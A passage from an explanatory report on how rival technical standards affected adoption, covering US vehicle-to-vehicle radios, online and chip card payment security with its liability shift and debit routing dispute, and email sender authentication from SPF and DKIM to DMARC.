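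The Michigan estimate of deaths also looks far too high. A three-year delay pushes the whole rollout back three years, so the loss can't exceed three years of the full benefit. On NHTSA's figures, that is at most about 1.8 million crashes and 4,000 deaths. The Michigan researchers counted all crashes between light vehicles, about 3.7 million a year, which could explain a higher number of crashes. But at the death rate the university gives, 0.06% per crash, 8.1 million crashes would cause about 4,900 deaths, not 44,558.

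The published death toll implies a rate of about 0.55%, which is close to the rate for all US road crashes, including those involving pedestrians or only one vehicle. The lower crash estimate is also inconsistent with the researchers' low-end assumption that the radios would be 25% effective, because a quarter of three years' crashes is 2.8 million, not 7.4 million. The university's summary may contain misprints. For instance, it gives the yearly take-up as 0.045% of the fleet, which presumably should be 4.5%. Even so, the 44,000 figure is too unreliable to use.

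McGurrin's estimates fit within the limits that NHTSA's figures imply. Under his plan, carmakers would install DSRC immediately and add C-V2X when it was ready. New cars would then carry both radios for 16 years, until nearly all the cars with only DSRC had left the road. He rejected a sudden switch because the early DSRC cars would have met too few other cars with DSRC to justify its cost.

The second radio and the extra software would add about 35% to the cost of the system in those years. If C-V2X took five years to arrive, the plan would cost $21 billion more than waiting but bring $145 billion to $195 billion in extra benefits, with future amounts discounted at 3% a year. The U.S. Department of Transportation publicized these results in *Rapid deployment of DSRC for connected vehicles can save thousands of lives*. The plan depends heavily on the mandate, because without one each carmaker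 would be paying for a second radio mainly to protect other companies' customers.

Most of the benefits the US lost by not adopting NHTSA's rule would have come after 2026. NHTSA's projections imply that, with a 2021 start, about 68 million vehicles, or 27% of the fleet, would have had radios by 2025. Both vehicles would have had radios in only about 7.5% of encounters, and fewer than a tenth of the vehicles with radios would have had the warning software. Slow fleet turnover would have kept the early benefits small whichever radio the government chose.

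Radio quality explains less of C-V2X's advantage in 5GAA's comparison than the headline suggests, because 5GAA also assumed that C-V2X would be more widely adopted. In the high scenario, C-V2X saves about 20,000 more lives than DSRC, but nearly nine-tenths of them are pedestrians and cyclists, because 5GAA assumed that smartphones would include C-V2X and never DSRC. Among people in vehicles, where it assumed equal adoption, C-V2X saves only 6% more lives. In the low scenario that advantage grows to 46%, mostly because 5GAA expected C-V2X to spread faster by coming with the cellular modems that carmakers were already installing.

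Ricardo Energy & Environment's *Safety of life study* (2018), a follow-up that 5GAA commissioned, shows the same effect for warnings about red lights, pedestrians and cyclists. If phones include direct C-V2X but not DSRC, C-V2X would prevent about 90,000 deaths and serious injuries by 2040, and DSRC about 27,000. If phones include neither, C-V2X would prevent about 24,000 and DSRC about 17,000.

5GAA modelled each radio as if the other did not exist, so its results don't measure the loss from having both. It argued, correctly, that incompatibility would matter little at first, because a car with either radio would mostly meet cars with none. With 10% of cars equipped, splitting them equally between the two radios reduces coverage by only half a percentage point. But 5GAA also assumed that vehicles stay in use for 14 years, so the incompatible cars from the early years would still be on the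 road when radios were common and the loss was much larger.

### How much of the delay came from rivalry?

Competition between the two radios caused none of the delay in the first 17 years or so. DSRC had no rival in the band, yet no carmaker sold a US model with it until the 2017 Cadillac. Some of that time went into research and writing standards. The first buyers also had little reason to want the radio, and carmakers' habit of putting new features in their expensive models first makes that problem worse. That approach works for a parking camera, but radios that only luxury cars carry will seldom come within range of each other.

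A mandate could have solved this, and the lack of one is probably the most important cause of the delay. NHTSA considered a weaker rule that would have let carmakers leave radios out but required any they installed to meet a common standard. That would have settled the choice of standard without forcing anyone to buy a radio. NHTSA rejected it because it didn't think enough cars would end up with radios, even with a common standard.

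The change of administration is a more likely cause of the mandate's initial failure than C-V2X. When the proposal stalled in early 2017, the C-V2X standard was only a few months old, and Qualcomm did not announce a chipset for it until that September. C-V2X did later give NHTSA a reason not to revive the proposal.

Demand for Wi-Fi spectrum also came before the rivalry, and Toyota's reversal suggests that this demand mattered a great deal. Toyota committed to DSRC in 2018 even though C-V2X was already a known competitor, but backed out over the prospect of losing the spectrum after a warning from the FCC.

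The two threats were connected, however. 5GAA had petitioned the FCC in 2018 for spectrum in the same band, and by 2019 the FCC was considering whether to reserve the remaining spectrum for C-V2X alone. If C-V2X had not existed, the FCC could still have given 45 MHz to Wi-Fi, but DSRC would probably have kept the other 30 MHz.

Cameras and radar weakened the commercial case for both radios. In 2016, carmakers agreed to make automatic emergency braking standard, which protects a buyer even if no other car has it. TuSimple, a driverless-truck developer, told Mobility Engineering that it would rely on sensors because it had to assume that other vehicles could not communicate. But sensors only partly replace radios. An engineer at Continental, a car parts supplier, said that sensors could not prevent 60% of serious and fatal accidents at intersections. NHTSA likewise chose its two warnings because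 they address crashes that sensors on the car can't avoid.

The evidence that rivalry caused delay is stronger after 2018. A Toyota researcher told a conference in early 2020 that companies would not deploy either radio until the industry agreed on one. An executive at Valeo, another parts supplier, said that the regulations and the battle between the two sides made it difficult to invest in the US and Europe. Both worked for companies with a stake in the outcome, but buyers have good reason to wait when either radio could lose, as the adopt-or-wait calculation showed.

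The clearest harm came between November 2020 and November 2024. Carmakers could install DSRC, which the FCC had decided to phase out, or C-V2X, which had no final technical rules and at first could not operate in the band without a waiver. Neither was an attractive investment. If there had been only one radio, the FCC would not have needed to write rules for a replacement, though moving existing users out of the Wi-Fi part of the band would still have taken some time.

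The rivalry could therefore account for at most about ten of the 27 years since 1999, and an estimate of four is easier to defend. Even those four years can't be attributed entirely to the rivalry, because without a mandate many carmakers might have waited anyway.

### Europe and China

Europe had the same two radios but regulated the spectrum differently. In 2019, the European Commission adopted a rule favouring the Wi-Fi-based radio, but member states blocked it that July, and the EU then let both radios use the band. By 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, Volkswagen was selling several models with DSRC, while BMW and Mercedes reportedly preferred C-V2X but had not installed it. EU regulators wanted the industry to pick one radio or make the two work together within about two years, and expected to pick one themselves if it did neither.

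Volkswagen went ahead without a mandate and despite a competing radio, which Toyota did not do in the US. The obvious difference is that Volkswagen still had spectrum to use. This compares only two companies, but it fits the view that the threat to the spectrum did more than the rival radio to stop Toyota. The European split probably also reduced the benefit to Volkswagen's customers, who might have had more cars to exchange warnings with if BMW and Mercedes had preferred the same radio.

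The Congressional Research Service reported in 2021 that China had decided to make C-V2X mandatory. The Valeo executive said that everyone would have to develop C-V2X for China, which he put at about a third of the market, and Ford cited China's plans as one reason it chose the same radio. But China combined a single radio with strong government backing, so even rapid adoption there would not show which of the two made the difference.

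After 14 December 2026, C-V2X will be the only vehicle-to-vehicle radio with its own spectrum in the US, but no rule will require carmakers to install it. If rivalry between the two radios was the main obstacle, American carmakers should then start installing C-V2X voluntarily. If the bigger obstacle is that the first buyers benefit little, most carmakers will keep waiting.

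## Payment cards: chip cards and online cardholder checks

In 1995, two camps published rival designs for secure online card payments. They merged the designs within months, but hardly anyone used the result. Between 2012 and 2014, American debit networks argued over an identifier stored on chip cards. They never agreed on a single one, but chip cards spread anyway. In both cases, agreement between the camps mattered less than what banks and shops stood to gain from installing the equipment.

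### Two designs for paying online

In 1995, an online shop had no good way to tell whether the person sending a card number owned the card. That June, Visa and MasterCard announced they would develop a common protocol to solve the problem. But Visa was working with Microsoft, and MasterCard with Netscape, which made the leading web browser. In late September, Visa and Microsoft published their own design, Secure Transaction Technology. Within a week, MasterCard published the Secure Electronic Payment Protocol, which it had developed with IBM, Netscape and others.

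The two designs were very similar, so the argument was largely about control. A Netscape representative accused Microsoft of trying to route every electronic transaction through itself, and some feared Microsoft would charge a fee on each one.

The split lasted about four months. On 1 February 1996, Visa and MasterCard agreed on a single standard called Secure Electronic Transactions (SET), with Microsoft and Netscape taking part. Cipher's *Credit Cards on the Net* (1996), a report in a computer security newsletter, gave late 1996 as the planned date for the first services. It also noted that Visa's website still carried a press release from the previous June, in which Visa had promised services in early 1996.

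By the camps' own schedule, the split caused a delay of less than a year. Finishing the standard took longer. Twentyman, a technology journalist, reported that the consortium published a first draft in June 1996 and planned to release the first full version a year later. The first products arrived in 1998, according to InformIT's *Introduction to Secure Electronic Transaction (SET)*.

### How SET worked

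SET gave a shop proof that the cardholder had authorized a payment, much like the proof the fish wholesaler wanted from the restaurant's agent. Clarke (1996) noted in *The SET Approach to Net-Based Payments* that anyone could build SET software without paying for a licence. Payments still travelled over the existing card networks.

The customer first had to install "wallet" software on a computer and obtain a digital certificate for the card. A purchase then took five steps:

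1. The shop sent the wallet its own certificate and that of its bank, and the wallet checked both.
2. The wallet wrote two messages. One was the order. The other was the payment instruction, including the card number, which the wallet encrypted so that only the shop's bank could read it.
3. The wallet computed a short fingerprint of each message, combined the two fingerprints, and signed the result with the customer's secret key.
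4. The shop read the order, checked the signature, and passed the encrypted payment instruction to its bank.
5. The bank decrypted the instruction, checked the signature again, and asked the customer's bank to approve the payment in the usual way.

The customer signed H(H(payment), H(order)), where H is the fingerprint calculation. The shop had the order and the fingerprint of the payment instruction, while its bank had the payment instruction and the fingerprint of the order. Each could confirm that the two messages belonged together without reading the one meant for the other. If a dishonest shop changed a $40 order to $400, the fingerprints would no longer match. The shop also didn't need to see the card number, so a hacker who broke into its computers would have had less to steal.

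### Why shops kept the web form

Shops already had a simpler option. A customer could type a card number into a web form, and the browser would encrypt it before sending it to the shop. The shop needed a certificate for its website, but the customer didn't need to install anything. The encryption kept eavesdroppers from reading the number, but it gave the shop no proof that the customer owned the card.

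SET was more secure, but a shop that adopted it still had to keep its web form, because almost none of its customers had the wallet software SET required. Suppose a shop sells $1 million of goods a year online and loses $10,000 to stolen card numbers. If 2% of its honest customers switch to SET, the shop still loses about $10,000, because thieves keep using the form. To stop them, the shop would have to remove the form and turn away the other 98% of its customers.

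Customers had little reason to install a wallet either, because their banks or the shops already covered most losses from stolen card numbers, and few shops accepted SET. The merger had resolved the incompatibility between designs, but early adopters still gained nothing.

SET suggests that a merged standard can still fail if the people who have to install it get too little in return. But SET is only one case, and its software was also complicated, so the idea needs testing against other standards.

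### A second attempt: 3-D Secure

In the early 2000s, Visa introduced a simpler check called 3-D Secure, which Arcot Systems had developed. The customer types the card number into the usual web form, and the shop sends the customer's browser to a page run by the issuer, the bank that issued the card. The customer enters a password there, or nowadays perhaps a one-time code or a fingerprint. The issuer tells the shop whether the check succeeded, and the shop includes the result in its payment request.

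MasterCard at first promoted a rival scheme, the Secure Payment Application, in which software on the customer's computer passed a one-time token to the shop through a hidden field on the payment page. Like SET, it had the problem that customers had to install something before shops could benefit. MasterCard later adopted 3-D Secure under its own brand name, and American Express, Discover and the Japanese network JCB did the same.

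3-D Secure also gave shops a financial incentive to use it. According to Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, US shops generally bear the loss from online card fraud, but the issuer bears it if the payment went through a 3-D Secure check. In the UK, the share of online merchants that accepted 3-D Secure rose from 25% in 2007 to at least 59% in 2011, according to surveys cited in Sullivan's *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* (Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City).

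Far fewer US shops adopted it, probably in part because an extra step makes some customers give up. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, fraud cost US merchants 15 cents per $100 of online debit purchases in 2019, according to Hayashi. If a shop makes $20 of profit on every $100 of sales and the check saves the whole 15 cents, the shop still ends up worse off if it loses more than 0.75% of its sales (0.15 ÷ 20). An offer to take over a shop's fraud losses is therefore a weak incentive if the shop would lose more profit from abandoned purchases.

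### Why a copied stripe works and a copied chip code does not

In physical shops, the main problem was counterfeit cards. A magnetic stripe holds the card number, the expiry date and a verification code that never changes. A thief can copy all of this with a hidden reader on a fuel pump and write it onto another card. When a shop swipes the copy, the issuer receives the same data as from the real card.

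A chip contains a secret key that it never reveals. For each payment, the chip combines the card's details with data unique to that transaction, such as a serial number, and uses the key to turn them into a one-time code. The terminal sends the code to the issuer, which has its own copy of the key and repeats the calculation. The issuer approves the payment only if the codes match and nobody has used that code before.

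Suppose a thief records everything a card sends during its 42nd payment, including the one-time code. If the thief sends that code again, the issuer will see that it has already been used. A forged 43rd payment would need a new code, which the thief can't compute without the card's secret key.

The code works only if both the card and the terminal have the technology, which makes it a coordination feature. Banks kept a magnetic stripe on chip cards so that customers could still use them at old terminals, but thieves could copy the stripe and use it there too. In the UK, which introduced chip cards between 2003 and 2006, counterfeit losses rose from £97 million in 2005 to £170 million in 2008. Losses later fell, which Sullivan attributes partly to upgrades on the European mainland that left thieves with fewer places to use a copied stripe.

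A chip also doesn't verify who is holding the card, so most countries combined it with a PIN. It doesn't protect online purchases in which the buyer only types in the card number.

### The American dispute over debit networks

Europay, MasterCard and Visa developed a common specification for chip cards in the 1990s, known as EMV after their initials. The other big card brands later joined them, so there was no standards war over the chip itself. The American dispute was about which network would carry a debit payment made with a chip.

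Many US debit cards work on both a card brand's network, such as Visa's, and a domestic network, such as Star, NYCE or Shazam. The networks charge different fees, so merchants want to choose between them. The Durbin Amendment, part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, gave merchants the legal right to choose between at least two unaffiliated networks for each debit card.

With a magnetic stripe, a merchant's payment system could look up the card number and pick a network. For a chip payment, the terminal instead selects an application on the chip by its application identifier, and each identifier belonged to one card brand. If the terminal selected MasterCard's Maestro application, for example, the payment went to MasterCard's network, according to a presentation by the EMV Migration Forum (2015), an industry group. Chip cards set up this way would have denied merchants the choice of network that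 the law required and cut the domestic networks out of the payment.

One solution was to put several applications on every card, which would make cards and terminals more complicated. The other was a shared identifier that any debit network could use, which would let the merchant choose the network. The domestic networks called for one in December 2012, according to CSCU, a credit union organization. The card brands were willing to offer one, but each wanted to use its own technology.

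By February 2013, Visa and MasterCard had made separate offers, and the domestic networks had rejected both. In March, ten debit networks chose Discover's technology instead, as PaymentsJournal's *Visa, MasterCard to Share Debit Application Identifiers for EMV* reported. Payment processors were supposed to be ready for chip cards by 1 April, but American Banker's *Debit Regulation, EMV and Finding Common Ground* notes that the date passed without a solution.

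The EMV Migration Forum recommended a single shared identifier on 1 July. On 24 July, the domestic networks agreed to accept Visa's and MasterCard's technology alongside Discover's, but still wanted an independent consortium to govern it. On 30 July, Visa and MasterCard agreed to license their technology to each other and offered it to the other networks (Visa, 2013), but they did not agree to independent governance.

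Governance mattered because a domestic network would rely on technology that a larger competitor controlled. The competitor could offer good terms at first and change them once millions of cards were in use. An analyst quoted in American Banker's *Visa, MasterCard Agree on Common AID for EMV Debit Routing* called control of the technology "a big issue" for the regional networks.

Hackers stole card data from Target and other retailers in late 2013. The breaches brought attention back to the dispute, according to American Banker's *Why First Data Chose Visa's Tech for EMV Debit Routing*. This fits the war-of-attrition model, in which a higher cost of waiting shortens the standoff.

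The domestic networks formed the Debit Network Alliance, which proposed to own a universal standard and license it to the card brands, as The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reported in March 2014. But Star had already decided in February to license Visa's identifier. Digital Transactions, another trade magazine, put Star's share of PIN debit payments at 20% to 25%.

Accel, Pulse and NYCE also signed up with Visa, and NYCE secured permanent access to the technology, as Digital Transactions reported. That removed much of the risk of relying on a competitor. Shazam's chief information officer told Digital Transactions that the network chose Visa because the terms preserved choice and competition.

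The industry never agreed on one shared identifier. By 2015, Discover, MasterCard, Visa, UnionPay and the Debit Network Alliance each had a shared identifier, and a debit card typically carried one of these as well as the card brand's own. Terminals can recognize several identifiers, so a card could still work at any shop with a suitably programmed terminal. This split was therefore much less harmful than the one between vehicle radios, where supporting both standards meant buying a second radio.

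Even so, arguments over the choice of network continued. In November 2016, Visa (2016) had to clarify that merchants could use only the shared identifier and did not have to ask customers to choose a network.

### Who pays for a counterfeit purchase

The debit dispute continued as the deadline for a liability shift approached. A liability shift is a rule that moves a loss to the party that has not adopted the safer standard. Visa announced in August 2011, and MasterCard in January 2012, that responsibility for some counterfeit losses would move from issuers to merchants on 1 October 2015.

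Suppose a thief uses a counterfeit card to buy a $500 television. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) and *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (Figliola, 2016) describe the rule used in the table. The rule's details varied slightly between networks.

| Customer's real card | Shop's terminal | Who bears the $500 before October 2015 | Who bears it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
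| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer | Issuer |
| Stripe only | Accepts chips | Issuer | Issuer |
| Has a chip | Stripe only | Issuer | Shop |
| Has a chip | Accepts chips | Issuer | Issuer, though the chip should stop the fraud |

The shift changed only one of the four outcomes, but that change gave both banks and shops a reason to act. Before the shift, a bank that issued chip cards saved nothing at shops with old terminals, and a shop that bought a chip terminal mostly saved money for the banks. After the shift, a bank could avoid the $500 loss by issuing a chip card, even if no shop had upgraded. Once customers had chip cards, a shop could avoid the loss by upgrading its terminal. Banks no longer had to wait for shops, so the shift solved the early-adopter problem that had made SET fail.

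The incentive was strongest where thieves were most active. If a new terminal costs $300, an electronics shop that would otherwise lose $500 a year to counterfeit cards recovers the cost in about seven months, while a bakery that would lose $20 a year needs 15 years. Upgrades were especially difficult and costly for fuel stations, and the networks gave them until October 2017, then extended the deadline to October 2020.

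The liability shift also did not decide which shared debit identifier would win, or require American cards to use PINs. But it did favor one technology, because a shop could escape the loss only by accepting EMV chips. The shift is therefore better evidence that changing who pays can speed up adoption while a narrower dispute remains unsettled than that it can replace choosing a standard.

The rule also depended on conditions that other safety features may lack. The card networks had contracts that reached both banks and shops, each loss had a dollar value, and payment records showed whether the card and terminal supported chips. A common specification already existed for the banks' cards and the shops' terminals.

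### More chips, but still a lot of fraud

Adoption rose quickly after the shift. The number of US merchant locations that accepted Visa chip cards grew from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019, about 80% of storefronts, according to Visa (2019). The share of in-person debit and credit card payments made with chip cards at chip terminals rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, not counting prepaid cards, according to Hayashi.

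It's hard to say how much of the increase the liability shift caused, because there is no comparable country that upgraded at the same time under different rules. Publicity about data breaches may have helped too. But the timing is consistent with the shift having an effect, and shops had little financial reason to buy new terminals before it.

Visa reported that counterfeit losses at merchants that had completed the chip upgrade were 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Across all US merchants, losses fell 62%. The first figure probably overstates how much fraud the chips prevented, because some thieves would have moved to shops that still used the stripe. The second figure includes those shops, so it better measures the overall effect.

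Figures from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, are less encouraging. Hayashi used its data to estimate fraud on ordinary debit cards, separating the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks from those that traditionally use PINs, such as Star and NYCE. The Kansas City Fed published an update in February 2026.

| Fraud per $100 of in-person debit purchases | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
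| Counterfeit, Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 cents | 9.1 cents | 8.0 cents |
| Counterfeit, PIN-based networks | 3.2 cents | 1.7 cents | 2.2 cents |
| Lost or stolen, Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 1.6 cents | 4.5 cents | 4.8 cents |

On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, the counterfeit rate for debit cards fell to 6.6 cents in 2017 but was back above its 2015 level by 2021. Hayashi suggests that thieves may have been making cards with copied stripes and deliberately damaged chips. A terminal that can't read the chip may use the stripe instead. Visa's figures end in early 2019 and include credit cards, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

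Lost and stolen card fraud rose because American banks mostly issued chip cards that used a signature instead of a PIN, and the card networks dropped the signature requirement in 2018. In 2023, in-person debit fraud of all kinds cost 14.2 cents per $100 on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks and 5.1 cents on the PIN-based networks. Across debit and credit cards, the figure was 1.0 cent in Australia and 0.7 cents in the European Economic Area.

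The liability shift moved fraud losses from banks to merchants more than it reduced them. Banks bore 59.8% of debit card fraud losses in 2011 but only 28.3% in 2023, when merchants bore 49.9%, according to PaymentsJournal's *Merchants Are Bearing the Burden of Debit Card Fraud*. These figures include online fraud, so the liability shift accounts for only part of the change. Total losses rose from about 8 cents to 18 cents per $100 over the same period.

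### Did the fraud move online?

Online card fraud rose as chip cards spread. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, found that counterfeit fraud fell from $3.05 billion in 2015 to $2.62 billion in 2016. Total in-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion, but fraud on remote payments, which are mostly online, rose by $1.17 billion.

Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because people were buying more online. If remote fraud had stayed at its 2015 rate of 15.45 cents per $100, the growth in purchases would have added about $0.37 billion. The remaining $0.80 billion came from an increase in the rate, and is close to the amount by which in-person fraud fell. This would be expected if thieves had moved online, but a single year's figures can't show that they did.

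Hayashi's longer record for debit cards gives less support to the idea. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, the online fraud rate rose by 2.6 cents per $100 in the two years before the shift and by less than 2 cents in the two years after it. She suggests that American thieves had less reason to move online because in-person fraud remained fairly easy, and that American online shops already had better defences than European ones had when their countries adopted chips.

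The move was clearer in the UK, where losses from internet, mail and telephone orders rose from £183 million in 2005 to £328 million in 2008, then fell as more shops adopted 3-D Secure. This suggests that chips and online checks work best together, because improving only one leaves thieves an easier alternative.

### Why the United States was late

The UK started its national rollout in October 2003, 12 years before the American liability shift. The debit dispute can explain very little of that gap. The Durbin Amendment dates from 2010. The main negotiations took place between 2012 and 2014, after Visa had set the 2015 deadline, and that deadline did not move for ordinary shops.

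The dispute may still have delayed chips on debit cards by some months. In September 2015, Visa had 67 million chip debit cards and 93 million chip credit cards in the US. By June 2019, it had more chip debit cards than chip credit cards. But banks could have started with credit cards for other reasons, such as the higher fraud losses on them.

Cheap telecommunications probably explain more of the gap. Almost every American terminal could contact the issuer during a purchase, so the issuer could check the account and look for suspicious spending before approving the payment. Secure Technology Alliance's *Chip in the U.S* links the country's continued use of the magnetic stripe to this low-cost network and the money banks had already invested in it. Live checks were less common in Europe, so chips were more valuable there because they could help approve a payment without contacting the issuer.

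The benefits of chips were also not obvious at first. In 2009, fraud cost about 11 cents per $100 of card purchases in the US and 9.7 cents in the UK, which had already switched to chips and PINs. The UK rate fell to 6.5 cents in 2011, only after the country had dealt with copied stripes and online fraud. A US bank looking at the British figures in 2009 could reasonably have decided to wait before switching to chips.

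Cooper and Zywicki, two law professors, argue that the eventual American switch was an efficient private response to more capable criminals. If so, some of the 12 years was sensible caution. But *The Changing Nature of U.S. Card Payment Fraud* (2010) found that conflicts of interest, inadequate incentives and poor coordination had slowed the industry's progress on security. The liability shift supports that finding, because shops upgraded in large numbers once they had to pay for the losses.

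Cost was another obstacle. Figliola estimated that the full transition would cost $6 billion or more, about twice the counterfeit losses of 2015. Chips would have paid for themselves in about two years if they had prevented all of those losses, but under the old rules shops would have bought the terminals while banks received most of the savings.

The US also had thousands of banks and credit unions to persuade. Shazam alone had about 1,400 member institutions with 10 million debit cards in total, an average of roughly 7,000 each. In the UK, a handful of large banks issued most cards and could plan the change together, with no debit routing law to satisfy. Even if the American networks had agreed on an identifier in 2010, they would still have faced the terminal costs, the many small banks and the old liability rules.

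## Internet security standards with and without rivals

Internet security standards allow cleaner comparisons than vehicle radios or payment cards, where there were several obstacles at once and it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from rivalry. Engineers have tried to stop computers from impersonating each other in email, routing and the directory of domain names, sometimes with competing designs and sometimes with only one.

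### One forged invoice and two ways to check it

The original email system did nothing to stop a criminal from emailing a restaurant in the name of its fish wholesaler and asking it to pay the next invoice into a new bank account. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in E-Mail* (Wong and Schlitt, 2006) explained that any computer sending mail could identify itself as any domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign.

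An email has two sender addresses. Mail servers use one, the envelope address, for example to return a message they can't deliver. The restaurant's bookkeeper normally sees only the other, in the "From" line. The criminal can put the wholesaler's domain in both.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the server that delivers the message:

1. The wholesaler publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The list goes in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names.
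2. The criminal's server contacts the restaurant's mail server and gives the wholesaler's domain in the envelope address.
3. The restaurant's server looks up the wholesaler's list and compares it with the network address of the server contacting it.
4. The criminal's server isn't on the list, so the check fails and the restaurant's server can reject the message.

The criminal can get around this by registering another domain, publishing a list for it, and using that domain in the envelope address. The message then passes SPF, although the "From" line still shows the wholesaler.

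DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks a signature:

1. The wholesaler's server uses a secret key to sign the text of each message and some of its headers, including the "From" line.
2. It attaches the signature, along with the name of the domain that signed.
3. The restaurant's server fetches that domain's public key from the DNS and checks the signature.
4. If someone has changed the bank account number along the way, the check fails.

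The criminal can't sign as the wholesaler but can leave the signature out. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) points out that the restaurant's server then can't tell whether the message is forged or the wholesaler doesn't use DKIM. The criminal could also sign with the other domain's key, and that signature would be valid. Neither check on its own protects the address the bookkeeper reads.

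### Sender ID and the end of MARID

Domain owners began using SPF in December 2003. The following year, the IETF set up a working group called MARID to agree on a standard for this kind of check. Microsoft's Sender ID, one of the main proposals, also used published lists of servers but compared them with an address from the message's headers, which is closer to what the reader sees.

Microsoft (2004) told the IETF that it had patent applications in the US, Europe and four Asian countries that would probably cover anyone who implemented Sender ID. It offered a free licence, but users had to sign it, and critics objected to its clauses on sublicensing and transfer, as Wagner (2004) reported in *Sender ID Still Making Tracks*. Open-source projects let anyone copy and redistribute their software, which is hard to reconcile with a licence that each recipient has to sign. In an open letter, *Apache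 projects unable to deploy Sender ID*, the Apache Software Foundation (2004) ruled out Sender ID for its spam filter and mail server.

The operating system project Debian also refused, according to Virus Bulletin's *IETF rejects sender ID* (2004). One of MARID's chairs reported rough consensus that the group should not ignore the patent claims, although members couldn't read the applications to see what the claims covered. AOL, until then the biggest supporter of Sender ID after Microsoft, withdrew its backing to continue with SPF, as Internet News' *IETF Shutters E-Mail Working Group* reported. The IETF closed MARID on 22 September 2004, a month after the group was due to submit its standard.

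The patents were only part of the problem, according to the closing notice, *IETF MARID Working Group to Close* (Hardie, 2004). Hardie wrote that participants had disagreed from the outset about what a domain should publish and how receivers should check it. Technical arguments hadn't changed anyone's mind, and data from early users didn't clearly favour one design. The licensing question made the designs harder to compare because members could no longer treat the comparison as purely an engineering matter.

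The contest continued without the working group. A revised Sender ID appeared that October. It reused the lists that domain owners had already published for SPF, and *Sender ID Rises From the Dead, Spooky Patent and All* (Seltzer, 2004) reported that it satisfied AOL. In 2006 the IETF published both designs as experiments and invited the community to observe their performance for two years.

Reusing the lists created a new problem, because Sender ID could read SPF lists but wasn't fully compatible with them. A wholesaler might have written its SPF list with only the envelope address in mind, and a receiver using Sender ID would apply the same list to a different address. If the two addresses legitimately belonged to different domains, as they can on mailing lists, the receiver could throw away genuine mail. The IETF's leadership warned of this in a note at the front of the SPF document.

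By 2012, domain owners had widely adopted SPF and largely ignored Sender ID (Kucherawy, 2012, *Resolution of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and Sender ID Experiments*). SPF reached the IETF's standards track in April 2014 with a revised specification (Kitterman, 2014), almost ten years after MARID's deadline.

The delay in actual use was shorter than those ten years. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) collects earlier surveys of the million most popular domains, in which 36.7% had an SPF record in 2014, 49.2% in 2018 and 73.6% in 2020. An SPF record is a line of text that a domain owner could replace in an afternoon if another design won, so owners had little reason to wait.

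### How DomainKeys and Identified Internet Mail became DKIM

Yahoo's DomainKeys and Cisco's Identified Internet Mail were also rival designs for signing email. Both put a signature in the message headers. DomainKeys kept the public key in the DNS, while Cisco's design sent the key with the message and let the receiver confirm it with the sender's domain.

The companies merged the two into DKIM and brought it to the IETF in July 2005, less than a year after MARID closed. DKIM kept its keys in the DNS, as DomainKeys had, and took much of its signature format from Cisco's design. The IETF published DKIM as a proposed standard in May 2007.

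This happened in the same years and at the same standards body as the SPF dispute, and concerned almost the same problem, so the existence of a rival can't by itself explain the different outcomes. The two signature designs were more alike than the competing designs in the SPF dispute, and their owners were willing to license them on terms that open-source developers could accept. Neither Yahoo nor Cisco sold the mail software that most of the other participants depended on, which may also have made agreement easier. Two disputes are too few to show which of these factors mattered most.

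### DMARC accepts either check

In 2012, a group of companies that included Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and PayPal published Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC). It uses both SPF and DKIM and connects them to the "From" line, which neither does alone. Under the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a message passes if at least one of the two checks succeeds for a domain that matches the visible sender's. By default, a subdomain counts as a match.

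| Message to the restaurant | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice, sent directly | Passes for the wholesaler | Passes for the wholesaler | Passes |
| Genuine invoice, forwarded unchanged from an old address | May fail, because the forwarding server isn't on the list | Passes for the wholesaler | Passes |
| Forged invoice, with the criminal's own domain in the envelope and signature | Passes for the criminal's domain | Passes for the criminal's domain | Fails |

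Requiring mail to pass both SPF and DKIM would have blocked some genuine forwarded messages, and choosing one would have forced users of the other to start again. DMARC could avoid choosing between them because a receiver can run both checks on every message with little computation.

The domain owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail. "None" means that the owner has no preference, "quarantine" that the owner considers the message suspicious, and "reject" that the owner considers it an unauthorized use of the domain. Receivers don't have to follow the policy, just as websites could ignore the browser setting Do Not Track. But mail providers have their own reasons to keep forged invoices away from their users, so their interests are fairly close to the domain owner's.

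DMARC protects only the exact domain. A criminal can still register a domain that looks like the wholesaler's, or use "Accounts, Harbour Fish" as the display name for an unrelated address, and pass every check.

DMARC had no serious rival after 2012, yet in 2018 only 5.1% of the million most popular domains had a DMARC record, according to the surveys in *Lazy Gatekeepers*. DMARC wasn't on the IETF's standards track until May 2026, so its early spread, like SPF's, didn't depend on formal approval.

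### Google and Yahoo make senders authenticate

As with car radios, much of DMARC's benefit goes to other people, while the domain owner does the work and risks losing genuine mail through a mistake. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced a receiver mandate, a rule under which a large recipient of traffic refuses or downgrades senders that lack a safety feature.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes the version that took effect in February 2024. It covers anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages in a day to personal Gmail accounts, and a domain that reaches the threshold once counts as a bulk sender permanently. These senders must use both SPF and DKIM, and the domain verified by at least one of them must match the domain in the "From" line. They must also publish a DMARC record, though its policy can be "none". Google began enforcement gradually, with temporary errors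 that identified what senders needed to fix, and increased both temporary and permanent rejections in November 2025.

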